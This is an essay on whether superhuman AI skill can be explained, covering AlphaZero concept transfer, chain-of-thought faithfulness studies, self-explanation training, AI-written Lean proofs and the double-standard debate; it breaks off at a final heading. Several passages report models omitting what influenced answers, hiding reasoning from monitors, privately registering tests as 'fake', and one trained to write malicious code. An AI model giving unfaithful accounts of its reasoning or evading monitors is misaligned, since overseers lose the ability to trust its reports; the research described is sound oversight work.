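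Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar objection to publicity in 1993, when he warned Congress that if members of the Fed's policy committee had to worry about their half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Soon afterwards the committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used computers to analyse the transcripts. They found that inexperienced members conformed more but also seemed to prepare better, and they thought the benefit of this added discipline outweighed the harm from conformity.

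So Greenspan was partly right, but his objection applies to publishing people's discussions, not to testing their results. A police department can count how often each officer's searches find a weapon without asking for better-written reports. It can also let officers record a hunch honestly when all they did was keep watching. If an officer could write "bad feeling, no other grounds" without being punished, someone could later compare that record with what he found.

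## Is superhuman AI skill harder to put into words than human skill?

An AI system's skill should be easier to put into words than a human expert's because engineers can record every number the system computes, run it a thousand times on slightly different inputs, and train it to answer questions about itself. With a detective, a police department can count how often his hunches turn up a weapon, but nobody can look inside his head to see what caught his eye. However, an AI system that outperforms every human may use concepts that no human has, and there may be no words for them.

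The evidence is hard to compare because some researchers have tested whether a system can state what guides it, some whether that statement is true to what actually guides it, and others whether people can use what they learn from the system. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

### The argument that the best abilities defy explanation

In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat the move as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

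In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that the valuable capabilities of large language models (LLMs) are always of this kind.

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does on every input.
2. A computer that followed those rules would be an expert system, like the rule-based programs of the 1980s.
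3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, and the abilities they miss are the ones that make it better than an expert system.

The weak point is step 3. It is true of the expert systems that people built by interviewing specialists, but the argument works only if it is true of every possible set of rules. A model's own calculations are a set of rules too, a long list of additions and multiplications, and a computer that carries them out is exactly as capable as the model. Cheng could reply that nobody can read such a list. Reading the eight billion parameters of a small model, at one a second, would take about 250 years. But then the argument depends on how short a good set of rules could be, and we can't tell that from the failure of programs from the 1980s.

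Chess also poses a problem for Cheng's view. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using human-readable rules for judging positions, which its makers had largely written. It was stronger than any human because it could apply those rules to about 200 million positions a second.

Cheng's deeper argument is that no list of if-then rules, however long, can capture variables that continuously affect each other. Cheng's example is a cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, who carves an ox perfectly. The cook's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed before. But the planets also pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes that pull in one line. Some skills may have no such compact description, but researchers have to check each skill separately.

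A theorem that Cheng cites better supports a weaker conclusion, that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. If so, a one-page summary of how a hospital's system reads scans will be wrong about some scans. But a patient usually wants to know about her own scan, and an explanation of one decision can leave out nearly everything the system would do with other patients.

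A machine can also learn concepts that humans already have. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless detected many human chess concepts in its internal activity. Apparently some ideas are so useful that any human or machine that gets good at chess will find them. It is harder to know what to do with the ideas that only AlphaZero has found.

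### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

Schut and colleagues tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to people. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, more than 16,000 in one of the layers they studied. They represented a concept as a matching list of weights, so that the strength of the concept in a position is

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

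where the z's are the network's numbers and the v's are the weights. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with one it rejected. They had a computer look for weights, as many of them zero as possible, that gave the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected one at every step. Where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they looked for a lower score. Weights that pass this test may pick out what the plan was for.

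The search produced many candidates, most of them familiar, useless, or relevant to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways. One was to search only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, so that any ideas they found would be ones it had learned late. The two versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger could expect to score about 61% against the weaker.

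They then checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if this version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

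Finally, they tested each remaining concept for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages. The novelty test shows only that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so a grandmaster might still have had the idea and decided against playing it.

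Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a test. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles illustrated the same one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

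| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The published article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but it is 9 by the article's own counts.) The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

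This is an impressive result for people who were already among the best in the world, but it is less certain than the article suggests. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, can't produce a standard error below about 0.3.

A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, so the players may have learned only that these puzzles had strange solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. They could have answered the objection better by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, as they had done with the early version of AlphaZero. They call the experiment a proof of concept,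 which seems right. The experiment also covers only concepts that a simple weighted sum can represent.

One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where a black pawn could advance and force it back to that same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the position of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

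So one can explain the move in words. Schut and colleagues had much more trouble explaining the concept that this puzzle is supposed to share with others that look quite different. They say it seems to involve using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That would describe much of strong chess, and they admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be clear. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If the player did learn the concept, it was by seeing examples, the way Polanyi's radiology students learned to read X-rays.

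The experiment therefore suggests that people can acquire a machine's tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. That may be enough for a player who wants to win, but it would not help an official who had to write to an applicant and explain a refusal based on a concept she had learned this way.

### Finding words for what a network sees

Researchers studying eye photographs had more success putting a neural network's skill into words. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues later trained their own network on this task and used images showing which regions influenced it to write down 14 possible differences between the sexes. Five held up when tested on new photographs and then tested again. One was that men's eyes had longer and more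 branching blood vessels. The team taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed at chance level and improved significantly.

Doctors don't need a retinal image to learn a patient's sex, but the study shows that a machine's ability can lead people to facts that nobody had put into words. The researchers tested whether the five differences between men's and women's eyes were real, which doesn't show that the network used them. Knowing that the differences are real is enough for a doctor who wants to learn the skill, but a patient who wants to know why the network reached a particular conclusion about her needs to know what it responded to.

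### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

Language models seem simpler to study because they can explain their answers in ordinary English, but their explanations can omit what influenced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right gave reasons that didn't mention position.

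More recent models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still often leave influences out. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it didn't mention the hint, so a reader can't assume that more thorough reasoning is more faithful.

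Another study at Anthropic that year, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, compared a model's explanation with its internal calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it had used. People explain addition this way in the texts the model learned from.

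Testing models with simple hints and small sums may make their written reasoning look less reliable than it is, because models can handle both without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished the steps people work through from their sudden impressions.

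It is unclear how long this will hold. A more capable model may be able to do harder tasks without writing anything down, and a monitor would then learn less from its written reasoning.

### Training a model to describe itself

If models don't explain themselves faithfully on their own, developers might train them to. Cheng thinks this must fail, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem as proof that a sufficiently complex system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and programmers can write short programs that print their own complete code.

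Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The first kind was about what a pattern of internal activity represents. A pattern active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, might represent city names. The other two were about what would happen if someone replaced part of the internal activity or removed some words from the input. Researchers already had other tools for answering these questions, and the team used those tools' answers to train and grade the models.

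For the internal patterns, another language model marked each description by how closely it matched the key, and its marks agreed with people's about 81% of the time. For a second measure, which needed no key, a program used the description to predict where in a text the pattern would be active, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the real activity. The table gives the marks for patterns that the models had not seen in training, and the correlations for complete internal states, which are a harder test. Both are multiplied by 100.

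| Source of the description | Match with the key | Prediction of complete states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, another company's model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The description of the most similar pattern in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |
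| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, and the model explained itself better than an unrelated model of the same size or a related one almost nine times as large could explain it. Li and colleagues call this privileged access. But the model's predecessor explained it just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal workings rather than a special view of itself. Two surgeons who trained together might explain each other's decisions as well as their own for the same reason.

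The scores also depend on an imperfect answer key. When Li and colleagues tested the key's own descriptions on the second measure, predictions based on those descriptions had a correlation of only about 0.43 with the real activity. Recognising a pattern for city names is also very different from explaining why a shadow on a scan is cancer.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied explanations closer to those a court or patient might want. They asked a model whether its answer would change if part of the question were removed, then removed that part and checked. In one task, the question included a suggested answer. In another, the model judged whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and the wording presented the user as either that person or an outsider. In the third, the model decided whether to refuse a request from a user with a stated role, such as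 a kindergarten teacher.

One risk of this training is that learning to explain itself could change the model's behaviour, so that its explanations accurately describe only what it used to do. Guo and colleagues trained the model on explanations of its earlier behaviour and penalised it for behaving differently, but its behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three tasks, even though its training explanations had described only the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

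Guo and colleagues also found that when they altered the model's internal activity, its answers and explanations tended to shift together (a correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that the explanations draw on some of the same processing as the answers. That overlap was missing when Claude described carrying the one.

So a model can learn to say that a hint affected it, which the people in Maier's cord experiment could not do. But the researchers told the model which hint to consider. Similarly, a patient who suspects that a hospital's system responded to her age can ask whether it did, but she won't know what to ask if the system responded to something nobody has thought of.

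### What a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the part of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the study by comparing models to people, who don't notice their brains adjusting their posture and breathing but can describe a plan to go shopping. The study makes no claim about whether models have experiences.

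Gurnee and colleagues calculated which pattern of internal activity makes a model more likely to write each word it can produce, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. They could then see which words a model was disposed to use at any moment, even if it never wrote them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

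They then divided the internal activity that represents a concept into the part made up of these word patterns and the rest. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped in the word patterns of a new concept, that concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at equal strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has almost no direct effect on its answers.

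This result seems to put a number on Polanyi's claim, but it doesn't show that 93% of the model's knowledge is tacit. Some of the remaining activity may just keep track of things like grammar, and a large share of the variance isn't necessarily a large share of the expertise.

Another experiment shows that some unreported information can become reportable. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about past events and asked it to continue. It used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" never appeared among its active word patterns. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model had already been using the distinction, and the right question was enough to make it reportable, just as the neonatal nurses could describe the signs of infection once an interviewer took them through a case.

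The method also lets researchers compare a model's statements with the words active inside it. Reviewers have never been able to check a judge's opinion against the words on her mind in this way. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active even though the model had written nothing about suspecting a test. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code.

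But the method finds concepts by looking for words, and its basic form looks only for single words. If a language model had a concept as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's bishop detour, the concept might show up as a jumble of loosely related words or not at all. The method may therefore work worst on the knowledge that makes a system superhuman.

### An explanation needs a listener

Human experts can give short reasons largely because they share training with their listeners. When a doctor tells a colleague that a patient is "drowsy", one word is enough because the colleague has seen hundreds of drowsy patients. A superhuman system shares less with its users. Even if it could describe perfectly what it responds to, a faithful description might include 40 interacting features, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. Listing only the five most important would be less faithful, and the other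 35 might have decided the case.

Chess players get around this limit by learning familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and people can learn a machine's concepts in a similar way. The ophthalmologists learned five new things to look for. With more time than a few dozen puzzles allow, the grandmasters might have found a name for AlphaZero's idea, and the next generation of players could have learned it from a book. On this view, superhuman skill may be harder than human skill to pass on in a sentence but easier to extract, because researchers can experiment on the system as often as they like.

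Researchers can measure whether people have understood a system's explanations by asking them to predict what it will do. If radiologists who have read the explanations can't predict the system's readings of new scans any better than radiologists who haven't, they have learned little from the explanations, however sensible these sound. Even if the radiologists' predictions do improve, their patients probably won't be able to follow the explanations. Patients would have to trust radiologists who had learned the machine's concepts, much as they now trust radiologists trained by other people.

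## What does a complete AI proof leave unexplained?

A radiologist who can't follow an AI system's reading of a scan has to trust it or ignore it. A mathematician has another option, because a proof can state every step, and a computer can check the steps even if nobody understands them. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results, many with computer-checked proofs. These proofs show what remains unexplained when an argument has no gaps.

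### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones and from a few axioms. It applies the rules of logic without requiring the further premises that Carroll's Tortoise demanded, and it checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it.

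noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a software company's commentary, explains what the kernel leaves to readers. An author can add an axiom and so assume what needed proving, or write "sorry" in place of a difficult step. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. It is much harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

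Lean defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes how a convention of this kind misled two experienced mathematicians, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll. Halfway through a project, they discovered that a statement Lean had accepted wasn't the theorem they had meant to prove, even though every step of the proof was valid.

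People can also disagree about whether a correct theorem is the one that matters. In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which is important in particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It described the result as part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved. If the objection is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean code has no errors.

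### A counterexample nobody was looking for

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well. From a point in the middle of a large grid, 12 others are at distance 5, because one can move 5 along an axis, or 3 in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all these distances into 1. At a distance of √65 there are 16 such points, and larger grids have room for distances that do better still. The number of pairs grows at least as fast as

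n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. This exponent falls towards 1 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians examined the proof, and in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version with their own reflections. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, then showed that the exponent can be about 1.014. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof. The Lean version assumes two older theorems, and people had to check by hand that it stated them correctly.

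Erdős's construction uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He multiplied more and more primes together (for example, 5 × 13 = 65) to get distances that occur more often. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

Sawin explains why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so there seems to be no reason to try a series of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample. He thought of making the systems more and more complicated, but found the prospect "very scary" and got nowhere.

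The finished proof doesn't have to explain the model's choices. For example, the model built its series in steps of three, although steps of two are slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues quote a line the model wrote while it worked that mentions possible "nuisances" with steps of two, but they still call the reason unclear. According to Arul Shankar, the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly attempts at a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the right one. His account doesn't explain why the model took that path. Timothy Gowers adds that a lot of the thinking may lie behind the written steps.

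Gowers also proposes a way to measure what an expert would need to hear to find the proof herself. If the shortest sufficient series of hints takes k bits, and she then needs time t to work out the rest, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

because she could also do without the hints and try all 2^k possibilities. Here she might need to hear that she should look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers guesses that the full series of hints is fairly short. But the first one is worth more than the single bit it takes to choose between "prove" and "disprove", since almost everyone believed the conjecture.

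Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together before the proof existed. If she is right, the model's main contribution was to look in the right place. It may have used good judgment or just kept searching longer than people would, and even a complete proof can't show which.

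### Whose argument is it?

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof and the model's narration of its thinking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. The written proofs fill 249 pages, but noze points out that checking the translation into Lean requires reading only twelve statements.

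However, Lean doesn't check citations. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one result, about packing balls in spaces of a thousand dimensions or more, depends on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but which OpenAI's paper presented as new. Another result settled an old question about groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine in an organised way. Francesco Fournier-Facio and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI originally claimed that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later corrected this. It said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

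The dispute is partly about credit, but a citation also tells readers where an idea came from and where they can learn more. When a person leaves one out, colleagues usually assume she didn't know the earlier work. Wood notes that they can't assume such ignorance of a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. A proof can therefore be valid without accurately explaining how the model found the result.

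The readable proof and the checked proof may even be different arguments. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, anyone who studies the paper learns an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

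### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the groups. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because a mistaken sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

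In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

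Many readers found the manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, however, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

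By contrast, Shankar called the May proof "human" and well written. But people at OpenAI had worked on that paper's presentation with an AI assistant, whereas most of the October results came from one fixed procedure. An AI proof's readability may depend largely on how much work someone puts into it afterwards.

In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes doing that work alone. A colleague had used ChatGPT to solve a problem that the computer scientist had been giving to other people since 2015. The proof took more than seven pages. Repeated checks by AI found no mistake, but the computer scientist couldn't keep all the notation in mind and found it hard to see why the argument worked. It seemed easier to prove the result again from scratch. The new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger. Knowing the answer in advance helped, as did years of work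 on related problems.

### Checked or understood

The mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known account of what such a proof leaves out in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. In a passage that Collas quotes, he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding," and rejected the idea that mathematicians measure progress in theorems. Checking an argument establishes that a theorem is true, but someone who understands the argument can also explain why it works, adapt it to other problems and judge where it will fail.

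Mathematicians can accept results that have been checked but not fully understood. In 1976 a computer worked through a large number of cases to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many people were upset, but Buzzard says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that the theorem is now in textbooks. He adds that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

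Daniel Litt, one of the first people to check the May proof, is hopeful about a future with far more machine proofs. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Litt imagines a library that already contains every possible proof. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading, because their job is already to understand things. But he also complains that in an early test of research problems, AI models produced thousands of pages of garbage alongside their correct proofs, and some of the errors were deep inside tedious calculations.

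Collas fears that proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them, and he cites Thurston's experience. As a young man, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field within a few years. Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. He later published more slowly and spent more effort explaining how he thought.

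The May result supports Litt's view, because people learned an idea from it that they could use elsewhere. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that had built on it, including one by Thomas Bloom, Sawin and two others that disproves another well-known conjecture. Bloom was more measured. He said the proof taught him that number theory has more to offer geometry than he had suspected, but gave him no powerful new geometric tools.

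But the May proof also had nine expert readers, and their version was only a few pages long. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Assigning nine readers to each of October's 372 groups of results would take 3,348 assignments. Lean can check all the proofs without those readers, but it can't explain the ideas behind the proofs.

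### Why a hospital has no Lean

A doctor could write her reasons in Lean too. If her hospital admits anyone who breathes too fast at rest, and her patient does, Lean would confirm that she has to admit him, but nobody doubted that. A reviewer wants to know whether someone counted the breaths correctly, whether the rule works for patients like this one, and whether the danger of sending him home outweighs the burden of a night in hospital. The reviewer needs an observation to answer the first question and records of other patients to answer the second. The third is partly a question of values.

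New information can also undermine a good medical argument, which can't happen to a valid proof because adding a premise never makes it invalid. For example, the case for giving a man aspirin after a heart attack no longer holds if he turns out to have a bleeding ulcer. To approve the treatment, a checker would have to confirm that the doctor had left out nothing important, and no set of formal rules can establish that.

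Collas observes that other scientists can in principle check a claim about the world by repeating the experiment, but not as fast as AI systems produce claims. A single decision is even harder to check, since nobody can send the same patient home twice and compare the results, and a council that approves 521 houses can't find out what the valley would have looked like with 365.

Computers can verify parts of medical and government decisions, such as the dose of a drug or whether an official applied a benefits formula correctly. For the rest, people would first have to agree on what to verify. For August's results, agreeing on that meant reading twelve formal statements. If an AI system recommended stopping a patient's treatment, his family could agree that its conclusion followed from its premises and still dispute the premise that a few more months of life weren't worth the pain.

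## Does tolerance of unexplained human judgment extend to AI?

Hospitals can't check a doctor's judgment the way the software Lean checks a mathematical proof, yet they let doctors act on impressions that nobody can fully explain. If that is reasonable, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI system that is more accurate than any doctor merely because nobody can explain its decisions. Several philosophers have called this a double standard.

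### The case for equal treatment

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people expect too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. They quote a researcher who says a loan application depends heavily on how the applicant strikes the bank employee in the first few seconds, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance than an unshaven one. An employee who turned down the unshaven applicant would probably cite his income, and might sincerely believe that was the reason.

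Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its grounds. But they see little use in demanding a system's inner workings, since nobody asks a judge how her brain works. They think AI systems should explain decisions the way people do in everyday life. People explain even a decision to buy a house or change career in a few sentences, often by naming the one factor out of three or four that mattered most.

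Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The first premise is plausible, given how often people misreport what influenced them. The second is weaker, since we may accept little transparency from people only because we can't get more. If a court could record everything that influenced a judge, it might well want to, and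 an AI system is far easier to examine than a person.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that it is wrong to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Following London, they say that people trust such drugs because of the trials and regulators behind them. Trials and regulation are good reasons to trust a drug, but a drug does one thing, and a doctor decides who should take it. An AI system that also made the doctor's decision would need more evidence than a trial of the drug.

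Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, makes a better comparison, between opaque AI systems and human experts. People who leave home before a hurricane rely on forecasters whose reasoning they can't follow, and a patient would need years of medical training to follow her doctor's. Ross argues that we often want transparency only as evidence that someone deserves trust. If institutions can provide other evidence, as they do when they license doctors, it may be ethical to use an opaque AI system too.

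She thinks this excuses only some opaque systems. When the stakes are high, she would allow one only if no transparent process could do the task equally well and the benefits outweigh the harm from failure. The developers must also be unable to explain the system in the time available, not just unwilling to pay for the work. So a court that could use Rudin's three short rules could not justify using a secret formula.

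But a patient who can't follow her doctor's reasoning can usually find another doctor who can. If nobody can follow a superhuman system's reasoning, the people who would have to license it understand it no better than the patient does. Ross recognizes part of this difficulty when she says that we trust licensing bodies because of their long record and that AI has no such history. She tentatively suggests counting epochs (complete passes through a system's training data) instead of years. That wouldn't help much, because repeated training on the same data isn't a record of performance in practice.

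### Reasons to ask more of machines

Ross reports that Günther and Kasirzadeh, also writing in 2022, accept that there is a double standard but consider it appropriate. One reason to agree with them is that a doctor who gives a reason for a decision is under some pressure to follow it with later patients, as Schauer pointed out. If a separate program writes an AI system's explanations, those explanations don't change how the system treats the next patient. Its developers could train it to behave as the explanations imply, but would have to do so deliberately and check that it worked.

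Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that we have a duty to make AI systems explicable when they help make morally significant decisions about people, though other duties can outweigh it. Accuracy might outweigh it in a diagnosis, or speed in an emergency. Cheon thinks that both the people who use a system and those affected by its decisions are owed explanations. A bank employee needs one to decide whether to follow the system's advice on a loan, and the applicant needs one to judge whether she can trust the result. She may not know whether her debts are too high for her income, but she can at least learn from the explanation that this was the issue.

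The duty to explain should probably have exceptions, but much depends on who decides when they apply. If a hospital can set the duty aside whenever an AI system is more accurate than its doctors, a superhuman system would never have to explain anything.

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a reliable AI system they can't explain, provided that someone can justify how it distributes benefits and harms. For example, if a system decides who receives donated organs, Babic and colleagues want to know whether the organs go to the right patients. Learning how the system reached each decision wouldn't settle that.

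They also argue that understanding a system can make people trust it less. They imagine an organ allocation system that is fair except that it slightly lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this system would trust it less, which is a good reason to want them to understand it, because it doesn't deserve their full trust. Without an explanation, someone could find the problem only by comparing results for different groups of patients, and few people would think to group them by the car they drive.

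### What people rely on when an expert can't explain

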